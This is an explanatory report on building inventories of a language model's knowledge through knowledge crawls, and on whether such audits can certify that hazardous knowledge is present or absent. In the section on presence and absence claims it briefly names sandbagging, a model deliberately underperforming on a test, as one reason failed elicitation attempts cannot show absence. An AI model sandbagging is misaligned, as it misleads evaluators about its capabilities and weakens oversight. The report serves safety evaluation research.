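# Inventories of what a language model knows, and whether they can certify that dangerous knowledge is present or absent

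## What a model's knowledge is, and what an audit would have to show

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. It is trained on text that includes encyclopedias, websites and scientific papers, and can then repeat many facts without looking them up. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to find out which facts a given model knows. Most have asked models fixed sets of questions and counted the right answers. More recently, others have had models write out everything they can on one subject after another, and stored the statements in a database. Such a database is an inventory of what the model knows.

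Some of what language models learn could help someone cause mass harm, and developers, governments and outside researchers want to know whether a particular model has learned it. Reading an inventory of the model's knowledge seems like a direct way to find out. Whether this would work depends on what it means for a model to know something, and on whether the auditor wants to show that dangerous knowledge is present or that it is absent.

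### How facts get into a model

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, uses the opening "The first person to walk on the Moon was", after which a good model gives a high probability to "Neil Armstrong". The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

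P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If "Neil" had a probability of 0.9, and "Armstrong" after it had a probability of 0.99, the full name would have a probability of about 0.89. Software usually picks each token at random, weighted by its probability, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of real text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The model picks up facts through this process, and nobody enters them one by one. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted fictional facts into the training text and tracked their probabilities. Knowledge of each fact built up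 through many tiny updates and faded unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. The models forgot some facts that appeared more than a thousand times in the training text and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. Even an auditor with the full training data could not determine from that data alone what the finished model knows.

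Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights alone, without documents or web search. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarizes research that traced many factual associations to one type of layer in the network. But this knowledge has no index, so researchers cannot simply look up what a model knows about Vienna. They have to question the model or measure its internal activity.

### Fine-tuning and refusal

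After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Fine-tuning seems to add few facts. Teaching a model new facts this way is slow and can cause hallucinations (invented or false statements that the model presents as fact), and *The Future of Facts* cites work suggesting that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

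Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked inside the network for what post-training changes. They gave models pairs of statements that differed only in the city, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied the internal activity from the true statement into the run on the false one, one position at a time, and noted where the copy pushed the model's verdict from false towards true. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps from before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, but the pattern of activity that goes with refusing a request differed between the two versions. The models were small and the facts simple, but the result fits the usual view that later training adds refusal and leaves the underlying knowledge where it was.

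Refusal is therefore distinct from ignorance. Some developers deliberately train models to withhold what they know. Under the training method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a model "retains the knowledge but does not surface it by default". Evaluators have begun to measure the two separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, covers both what models know about hazardous biology and how often they refuse to share it. An inventory built from a model that refuses will have gaps, and readers may mistake them for ignorance unless the inventory records refusals separately from "don't know" answers.

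Two other measures aim at the knowledge itself. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training text, and unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning on the grounds that a model without the knowledge cannot help a malicious user even when its refusals fail.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

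When people say that a model knows something, they may mean that it states the fact when asked, that someone can bring it to state the fact, or that its internal activity encodes the fact. The three can come apart over a single harmless question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The researchers drew 1,000 answers from the model and scored the candidates in several ways, including these:

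| Candidate answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Score from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

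The model answers "BMW" about three times in four, so it does not know the maker in the plain sense of stating it when asked. Sampling repeatedly helps a little. "Volvo" appeared among the thousand answers, possibly because the word is in the question, but "Volvo Buses" never did. At a rate of 1.2% per try, a sample of a hundred answers would still miss "Volvo" about three times in ten. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer helps more, since it rates "Volvo Buses" as almost certainly correct, but it rates "BMW Group" just as highly. Only the scores in the last column rank both right answers above all the wrong ones. They come from a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on the model's output probabilities.

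*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines encoding by behaviour, because few outsiders can look inside the leading commercial models. The test gives a model the passage that leads up to a fact in its Wikipedia article. The model encodes the fact if it then states it correctly in more than half of its gradable tries on at least one of two such tasks. To count as knowing the fact, it must meet the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, which vary the wording and the direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Every fact came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour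 as training text, so the high encoding figures may not hold for specialist subjects.

Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the right prompt would elicit some facts that seem detectable only with a probe. If so, people will be able to get a model to state more of what it encodes as they find better ways of asking. Misuse depends on what people can get the model to state, and an audit establishes that only for the methods it used.

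### Knowledge or belief

Not everyone accepts the word "knowledge" here. Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argues that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood and only models which words are likely to follow which. He allows that it "encodes" or "stores" knowledge as an encyclopedia does. People who build inventories have a more practical reason for doubt, because their databases contain many errors. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) consider "belief base" as good a name as "knowledge base" for what they collected. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) describe a newer tool for making inventories in *GPTKB Studio*. One inventory made with it records GPT-6 Luna's statement that the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco has two wings near its base, when they are actually near the top.

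Smolin and Wilder (2026) defend the term "belief" in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in three fields, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For each case they made 16 different requests, ranging from probability estimates to decisions and bets. If a model has something like a belief about a case, a single number for its degree of confidence should predict all of its responses. For the most capable models, this number ranked responses in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, but it did much worse for weaker models. The result makes belief a useful description of behaviour, but it doesn't answer Shanahan's objection, which was about a model's access to truth rather than how predictable its answers are.

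I think most researchers in the area would agree that an auditor can leave open whether a model believes the statements it contains, just as a librarian can check whether an encyclopedia has an entry on a subject without asking whether the encyclopedia believes it. But an inventory includes false statements as well as true ones, so its length overstates what the model knows in the ordinary sense of the word.

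### Why researchers moved from benchmarks to inventories

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, so it can find only the knowledge that its designers thought to ask about. Hu and colleagues call this limit availability bias, following the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Giordano and Razniewski point out in *Beyond Questions* (2026) that a model may have substantial knowledge that no question covers, and that a high score does not imply broad knowledge. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on the internals of models, where one must also "know what to look for to find it".

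The proposed remedy is the knowledge crawl, in which a researcher asks a model for everything it knows about one thing, then about each thing named in the answer, and so on. The model answers in triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Vienna, capital of, Austria). Hu and colleagues crawled GPT-4o-mini and found substantial knowledge of art periods and people's hobbies, which existing knowledge bases did not cover.

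A crawl reduces the designers' influence on the result but doesn't remove it, because somebody still writes the prompt. Hu and colleagues describe their output as a lower bound because a better prompt might bring out more. They also note that their count covers only encyclopedic knowledge, while models hold procedural knowledge as well. This is a serious gap for a safety audit, since know-how can matter as much as facts about named things.

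### What counts as hazardous

Hazardous knowledge is information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is hard to define what counts as material help. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, write that the field lacks a clear definition of hazardous information, and they treat the threshold of risk as a gradient rather than a line. They sort biological knowledge by who should have access to it. A narrow top tier is off limits to general users, a middle tier of sensitive research should be open to verified scientists, and no model should refuse the broad remainder. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 test prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review, but other specialists could reasonably have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

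Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protection and harm. Li and colleagues warn that removing it from a model may hurt defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that most capabilities can be dangerous when people apply them in particular ways, so evaluators should study the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour instead of checking whether "dangerous capabilities" are present. This objection is strong for the large body of moderately dangerous knowledge, but weaker for the small amount that is most dangerous and has few legitimate uses.

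There is no agreed complete list of hazardous items, and there may never be a public one, because a full list would be a hazard. Li and colleagues built their public test from material close to the dangerous information and removed the sensitive parts. Experts also cannot list hazards that none of them has thought of, so availability bias also applies here, where its consequences are most serious. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, expect evaluators to overlook some threats, partly because models learn from a far wider range of data than any person does.

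### Presence claims and absence claims

A presence claim is a claim that a model has a given piece or kind of knowledge, and an absence claim is a claim that it does not. The two differ in their logic. Let H be the set of hazardous items and W the set of ways of asking.

- **Presence:** for some item in H and some way in W, the model produces the item.
- **Absence:** for every item in H and every way in W, the model does not produce the item.

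One verified statement is enough to show that a model has a piece of dangerous knowledge. The statement must be true, must come from the model's weights rather than a web search, and must not be a lucky guess, which succeeds one time in four on a question with four options. Showing that dangerous knowledge is absent would require covering two sets that nobody can list in full, so no number of failed attempts is enough. An attempt may fail because the model lacks the knowledge, the question was poor, the model refused, or the model deliberately underperformed on the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

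Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate the asymmetry with a cybersecurity test whose first result was far below what the model could do. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of one class of tasks. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with repeated attempts.

Li and colleagues are more hopeful, writing that a model with a low score on their questions likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This is a reasonable claim about likelihood, provided that the questions sample the subject well and the model answers as best it can. How much a low score lowers the odds that the knowledge is there depends on those two conditions. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) takes a middle position, recommending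 that results be treated as lower bounds, with an added safety margin.

An audit may be able to support a narrower claim, that attackers could not get certain knowledge out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart grant that for misuse by people, only what people can draw out of a model matters. Evaluators who were reliably better at this than any attacker could therefore say something useful about what attackers would fail to get. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluators meet that condition, and they note that publishing or leaking a model's weights puts attackers in essentially the same position as evaluators. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise judged that tests at the time could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

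### The steps of an audit

Giordano and Razniewski describe a procedure for measuring ordinary knowledge that a safety audit could use as its basic structure. They choose subjects, collect reference documents on each, have the model state what it knows, and check its statements against the documents. They report precision, the share of the model's statements that the documents support, and recall, the share of the documents' facts that the model stated.

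Auditing a model for hazardous knowledge would mean choosing the items, drawing out answers, checking them, estimating what those three steps missed, and then drawing an inference. To estimate what was missed, the auditor needs coverage, the share of the model's own knowledge of a subject that the inventory contains. Recall doesn't measure this, because it compares the model with a set of documents. The documents are also incomplete. In a sample of 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski found that a collection of 20 web documents held 55% of the information in a collection of 50.

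A claim that knowledge is absent rests almost entirely on the estimate, whereas one checked item is enough to show that knowledge is present. The auditor also has to specify what "knows" means in the claim. It is easy to show that a model does not state an item when asked, but this gives little protection. It would be more useful to show that nobody with a given level of skill, time and access can get the item out of the model. Showing that the weights do not encode the item at all would be stronger still, and would require evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers.

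## Crawling a model's knowledge by repeated prompting

A knowledge crawl explores a model much as a search engine explores the web, except that it follows the names in the model's answers instead of the links on a page. Since 2023, the inventories it produces have grown from dozens of statements to about a hundred million. It is harder to establish how many of the statements are true.

### The first crawls

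In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) crawled GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They started each crawl from a single seed, such as Alan Turing, and split the work into small requests. They asked GPT-3 which relations apply to Turing, such as where he was born or studied, and then asked for the object of each relation, such as King's College. Most requests opened with worked examples from Wikidata, a large database of facts that volunteers maintain.

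GPT-3 tended to answer questions even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. The researchers therefore looked for questions it got wrong and added some of them to the worked examples, with "Don't know" as the answer. GPT-3 then gave that answer more often, which removed many errors but also some true facts. To recover some of those facts, the researchers asked about each subject and relation under several names, such as "occupation" and "profession". They kept an object only if at least two phrasings of the relation produced it.

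On 100 test subjects, 54.6% of the statements from a plain version of the crawl were correct when it stopped one step from the seed, and 43.4% when it went on to a second step. The full version reached 83.3% and 82.0%, and about 91% in both cases for 20 very famous subjects. But it produced fewer facts, averaging about 70 in a two-step crawl on the subjects used for development, compared with 88 for the plain version.

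Cohen and colleagues stopped the crawl after two steps, partly because of the cost and partly because errors spread. When a model names the wrong thing, the next questions are about that thing, and the answers lead the crawl further astray. They reported only how many correct facts they had found. Nobody has a full list of GPT-3's knowledge, so they couldn't calculate what share of it the crawl had found.

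### One crawl, step by step

Hu and colleagues simplified the method so that it could run on a far larger scale. They crawled GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and called the resulting inventory GPTKB. Their seed was Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who wrote about interlinked knowledge in 1945. The crawl ran as follows:

1. The program puts one name, Vannevar Bush, in a queue.
2. It takes the next name from the queue and asks the model for everything it knows about that subject, as triples.
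3. It collects the objects of those triples. For Bush they include MIT, where he worked, and Everett, Massachusetts, where he was born.
4. It asks the model which of the objects are named entities, meaning things with proper names, such as people, organisations and works of art. It sets aside dates, numbers and ordinary phrases.
5. It adds the new names to the end of the queue and returns to step 2.
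6. When the crawl is over, it merges duplicates.

The request in step 2 tells the model that a very popular subject may deserve 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one only five or ten. Without this guidance, the number of facts varied too little between subjects. The request also tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. Step 4 keeps the crawl from drifting into vocabulary and translations, as early versions without it did.

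New names go to the end of the queue, so the crawl moves outwards in layers. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The choice of seed matters little because almost any subject leads within a few steps to a famous one, which leads to many others.

Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl at a depth of ten layers, after the program had asked about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million. For the other half, the model returned an empty list. The request called for an empty list if the model did not know the name or did not consider it a named entity, so an empty list could mean either. A refusal would look the same, so the crawl lacks the separate record of refusals that a safety audit would need.

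Merging duplicates was the roughest part. The model had used 788,000 different names for relations, many of them variants such as "isA" and "instanceOf". The program converted each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and merged rarer names into similar, more common ones, which left 567,000. It also merged entries for people when they shared a birth date, 30% of their triples and similar names. It did not merge entries for anything else, so the river Elbe stayed in the inventory under at least five names. Three of those entries gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

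The finished inventory held 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects. The crawl took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

Hu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 triples. They searched the web for each triple's subject and object together and gave the top five snippets to another model, Llama-3.1-70B, which labeled 31% of the triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. "Plausible" means roughly that the snippets fit the triple without confirming it, so the share of true triples could be from about 31% to 92%, depending on how many of the plausible ones are right.

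A similar check could not verify the existence of 17% of the subjects, some of which the model had invented. For example, it made up a series of fictional characters, including Agent 71 and Agent 72, by adding successive numbers to a real name. Each invented name produces more than one wrong line, because the program adds it to the queue and then asks the model to describe it.

The web check confirmed a higher share of triples from larger models. On samples of about 20,000 subjects each, it confirmed 38% of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. The researchers could not afford a full crawl of GPT-4o, which they estimated would cost about $825,000.

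### What GPT-4.1's inventory contained

A year later, prices had fallen enough to use a stronger model. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the same method on GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's best models. An automatic check found 75.5% of triples true and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false, and most of the rest were too garbled to judge.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses this inventory and contrasts its 75% accuracy with the 90.2% that GPT-4.1 scored on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The two figures measure different things, because an exam offers a choice of answers on subjects its designers picked, while in a crawl the model writes statements about subjects it named itself. The gap still shows that a high exam score is a poor guide to how reliable a model's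 statements are in general.

The range of subjects is the more serious finding for a safety audit. In a random sample of 1,000 entries, 60.0% fell under the humanities, 23.8% under the arts, 0.2% under science and 0.0% under health. People made up about a fifth of the inventory, followed by films and companies. This skew probably comes more from the crawl's method than from GPT-4.1's knowledge, because the crawl follows proper names, and much of science concerns processes and quantities that have none. A general crawl could collect a hundred million triples and still include very little on the subjects an auditor cares about, which is one reason to restrict a crawl to a single subject.

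The inventory also reflects how OpenAI trained the model. It lists 1.16 women for every man, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata, a difference Ghosh and colleagues attribute to deliberate correction of gender bias. They found almost no sensitive personal data, with phone numbers in only two entries and an email address in one, and they describe the model's knowledge as well filtered. However, they add that their analysis offers no formal privacy guarantee and that research on attacks designed to extract private data is a separate matter. Likewise, finding no dangerous knowledge through general requests for facts is only weak evidence that targeted requests would find none.

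The inventory was also inconsistent. Only 16% of the triples that listed one person as another's spouse had a counterpart in the other direction. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right spouse 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made up an answer in the remaining cases.

To examine the errors, the researchers checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify. Of these, 32 attached a wrong object to a real subject. One placed William McKinley in Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th. Nine had subjects that were ambiguous, very obscure or non-existent. The last nine had relations that made no sense, such as an entry that gave a film-database number as the "method" of the television series *Connections*. The researchers think that these mostly arose when the program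 merged relations, so the model may have had the fact right. An auditor therefore can't assume that a false entry came from the model.

Despite its faults, the crawl found knowledge that nobody had thought to test. Among 18th-century dates, 1753 and 1758 stood out sharply. In those years Carl Linnaeus published the works that founded modern plant and animal naming, and the model had stored thousands of species with the year each was first described.

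### Telling apart things with the same name

The first two versions of GPTKB identified each thing by its name alone. This works badly when one thing has several names, as with the Elbe, or when several things share a name. "Munich" is both a city and a 2005 Steven Spielberg film, and the older method would put the facts about both under one entry. Merging entries at the end of a crawl can't repair this, because by then the facts are mixed.

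*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents GPTKB 2.0, which identifies what each name refers to as it comes up. Every entry has a number, a one-sentence description and a list of alternative names. GPT-5.1 supplies the facts and descriptions, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini makes most of the decisions about names.

Suppose the crawl has produced the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), and the inventory already has an entry for the city. The program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names and gives them to GPT-5-mini, along with their descriptions and the new triple. GPT-5-mini can match the name to one of these entries, label it as new or label the case as uncertain. An actor's notable work is unlikely to be a city, so it labels this Munich as new. GPT-5.1 then writes a description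 of the film, and the program compares it with the descriptions of any other entries called "Munich". This second comparison matters for very common names such as "Faculty of Law", which has 309 separate entries in the inventory, because the first comparison covers only five candidates.

If the model finds a match, the name becomes an alias of the existing entry. "The Big Apple" became an alias of New York City, for example, and the United States entry ended up with 128 names. When the program later prompts GPT-5.1 for facts about an entry, it includes the entry's description to make clear which Munich is meant.

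The program holds back repeated mentions of a new name until it has dealt with the first, which slows the crawl. If it handled two mentions of a new thing at once, it would find neither in the inventory and would add both as separate entries.

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, show the benefit by comparing their inventory with a version that identifies things by name alone. The simpler version has 2.3 million entries, compared with 1.6 million in GPTKB 2.0. It lists 365 members of the eurozone, while GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 and the true number is 21. In a sample of 100 cases in which the program had merged two different names, nine merges were wrong. A wrong merge attributes one thing's facts to another, so it can turn two true statements into a false one. Readers can look up the evidence behind each merge decision on the inventory's website.

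The three inventories compare as follows:

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true by an automatic check | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

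For GPTKB 2.0, one of the researchers also checked 200 triples by hand and found 94.5% true and 2% false. A second researcher checked 100 of these and found 90% true.

The rapid improvement in the last row of the table may partly reflect a change in the checks, though the models surely improved too. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge was a model that wrote its own web searches and saw a description of each subject. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the descriptions help a reader understand the triples, since nobody can check a fact about "John Martin" without knowing which John Martin is meant. But a language model also wrote the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that they could bias the judge.

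The choice of judge matters even more for the count of false statements. Hu and colleagues gave triples without descriptions to three judges, which labeled between 76% and 84% of them true. Llama-4-Scout, which worked from fixed searches, labeled 19.9% false. The other two wrote their own searches and labeled less than 2% false, putting most of the doubtful triples under "plausible". The figure of 19.5% false triples in GPTKB v1.5 also came from a Llama model with fixed searches, so it may be too high. But the hand check found 14% false, so the choice of judge can't account for the whole figure.

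### From triples to encyclopedia articles

Triples are easy to count, but they leave out much of what a model can say, such as explanations and the course of events. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write whole encyclopedia articles from memory, again starting with Vannevar Bush. The model drafts an outline to suit the subject, writes the article, and marks terms that deserve their own articles. The program drops general terms such as "engineer", keeps specific ones such as "Office of Scientific Research and Development", merges duplicates, and queues the remaining terms. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way. They contained 70 million links, of which 1.5% added a new entry to the queue.

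To check an article, a second model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten separate claims from it. The program then searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording can't influence the results. GPT-4.1-nano labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable from the evidence. It may label a claim refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, and a claim that the evidence doesn't address counts as undecidable. A person who reviewed 99 of these verdicts agreed with 88% of them.

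Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random and found that Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. In those articles Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and could not decide 30.5%. The results depended heavily on how far a subject was from the seed:

| Steps from Vannevar Bush | Subjects that Wikipedia covers | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims undecidable |
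|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The first row is based on only ten articles, and the other two on samples of 200 subjects each. For subjects that Wikipedia did not cover, the researchers used a selection of other reputable websites. These had usable material on 311 of 433 subjects and supported 57.6% of the claims about them.

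*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, sums up the result by calling the model's main failure "silence, not error". "Silence" here means that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted nearly a third of the model's claims. The phrase could easily be misread as saying that the model gave no answer when it did not know.

The main paper suggests that the undecidable claims are knowledge that the checks could not reach. Some certainly are. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims and had nothing on the other six, but other websites supported five of those six. However, the companion paper concedes that the evidence can't distinguish little-known facts from plausible hallucinations. The low share of refuted claims doesn't show that the undecidable ones are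 true, because false claims about obscure subjects are rarely contradicted anywhere. If a model credits a minor architect with a prize that she never won, no website is likely to say that she didn't win it. Such false claims will nearly always be classed as undecidable, and the share of undecidable claims is highest far from the seed.

The prompting method also affects how much a model makes up. In a trial with 500 articles per setting, the share of undecidable claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4% when GPT-5-mini first listed facts in which it was fairly confident and then based the article on them. This step raised costs by about a third, so Saeed and Razniewski left it out of the full crawl. Allowing the model more reasoning before it wrote increased the share of refuted claims from 4.5% to 8.2%, apparently because longer reasoning added speculative detail.

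### Models that guess

How many inventions an inventory contains depends largely on what the model does when it doesn't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of this at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. It asks 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and measures whether models recognize the gaps in their knowledge as well as how much they know. The company calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

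hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. It is 100% for a model that always guesses and is never partly right, however much that model knows, and 0% for one that always admits ignorance.

By late 2026, models differed widely on this measure. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the lowest rate as 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, but its net score, which penalizes wrong answers, was 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51%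 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

A simple calculation shows what such rates could do to an inventory. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the facts that a crawl asks it for, and that it makes up an answer to a share *h* of the rest. The share of true entries in the inventory is then

k ÷ (k + (1 − k) × h)

With the rates above, this gives:

| Hallucination rate | True entries if the model knows half the facts | True entries if it knows a tenth |
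|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 74% |
| 51% | 66% | 18% |
| 92% | 52% | 11% |

Even a model that guesses freely produces a usable list for well-known subjects, but most of its list for obscure ones would be false. Real crawls may do better, because they let the model choose what to say and invite it to return nothing. The accuracy of GPT-4.1's triples did not fall noticeably with distance from Vannevar Bush, which suggests that a crawl stays closer to what a model knows than a set of hard questions does. But an auditor looking for specialist knowledge would have to prompt the model near the limits of what it knows, where the calculation predicts mostly false entries.

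### What to do with entries that nobody can check

An entry supports the claim that a model knows something only after someone has verified the entry. A web search is usually enough to check entries about the Elbe or the eurozone, but entries about hazardous subjects would need specialists, who are few and would have to work under security precautions. If about 30% of claims were undecidable, as in LLMpedia, the specialists would have about 3,000 claims to resolve in an inventory of 10,000, and some of these might be testable only through experiments too dangerous to run.

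The auditor could discard every entry that published sources don't confirm. That would remove most of the inventions, but also true statements that are hard to find elsewhere. Those are the statements a crawl is best placed to discover, and they may be the most worrying, since a model that only repeats Wikipedia adds little to what anyone can look up. If the auditor kept the unconfirmed entries, the inventory would overstate the model's knowledge by an unknown amount.

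A model that rarely guesses would make the crawl's entries easier to check, so auditors should prefer to crawl such models when they have a choice. It would not help them show that a model lacks a fact. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a fact missing from an article is not evidence that the model lacks it, since each article is a single attempt. A wrong entry isn't good evidence of ignorance either. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for people's spouses, it made up most of the answers, although it had already stated the same marriages when asked about the other partner during the crawl.

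## Searching one subject in depth

A general crawl may barely cover the few subjects that matter to a safety audit, so an auditor needs a narrower search. Several groups have built searches that explore a single subject in more depth.

The simplest way to search one subject in depth is to name it in the crawl's prompt. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) told the model to return nothing about names outside the chosen topic, which kept most of their crawls small enough to finish.

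Parović, Li and Du (*Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, 2025) first had the model draft a plan of the subject. For books, the plan listed the kinds of thing to record, such as authors, publishers and characters, and how each relates to a book. The model then filled in the plan over four rounds, for example by naming ten more books by an author it had already mentioned. Llama 3.1 70B's list grew from 309 entries after the first round to 26,466 after the fourth. For most kinds of entry, more than 80% matched Wikidata after the first round, but only 52% of the final list did. Matching undercounts true statements. Of 180 unmatched relations the researchers checked by hand, 103 were correct but worded differently or missing from Wikidata.

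Both methods look for named things and their properties, which leaves out much of a technical subject.

### Four ways to question a model

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, collected single statements of three kinds: facts, concepts and procedures. Including procedures fills a gap in the large crawls, which recorded only encyclopedic knowledge. The researchers chose three subjects from computer science (deep learning, machine-learning systems and probabilistic methods) and compared four strategies:

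- Plain follow-up: the program asks for everything on the subject, then keeps asking "What else?"
- Self-review: before each new request, the model looks over its list so far and considers what is missing.
- A panel of experts: the model thinks up 3, 10 or 20 kinds of expert on the subject and answers as each of them, adding five new points at a time to a shared list.
- A tree of subtopics: the model divides the subject into branches, divides each branch again, and lists what it knows about each of the resulting subtopics. Five branches at each of the two levels give 25 subtopics.

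Yang and colleagues expected the tree to work well because models tend to stay in a "comfort zone" of generic statements, and fewer of these apply to a narrow subtopic.

### The filter and the stopping rule

The raw answers contain repeats and padding, so each statement goes through three checks. The program first compares the statements' embeddings and merges any pair with a similarity above 0.92, on a scale where 1 means identical. If the similarity is between 0.70 and 0.92, another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, decides whether the two statements express the same fact. DeepSeek-V3.1 then judges whether each remaining statement is a real piece of knowledge about the subject. For example, it would accept a statement that gives a common training algorithm's default settings, but reject "Deep learning uses optimizers" as too generic. In the runs that compared models of different sizes, the first two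 checks removed 2.9% of statements on average, and the third removed 14.0% of the rest.

The program also needs to know when to stop. After each turn, it calculates two figures:

growth = new items ÷ items already held

share new = new items ÷ items returned

The search ends as soon as growth falls below 1%, the share of returned items that are new falls below 10%, a turn produces fewer than three new items, or the search reaches 15 turns. Suppose a search on the history of chess holds 400 items, and the next turn returns 60, of which 5 are new. Growth is 5 ÷ 400 = 1.25%, and both this and the count of five new items are high enough to continue. But only 5 ÷ 60 = 8.3% of the returned items are new, so the search stops.

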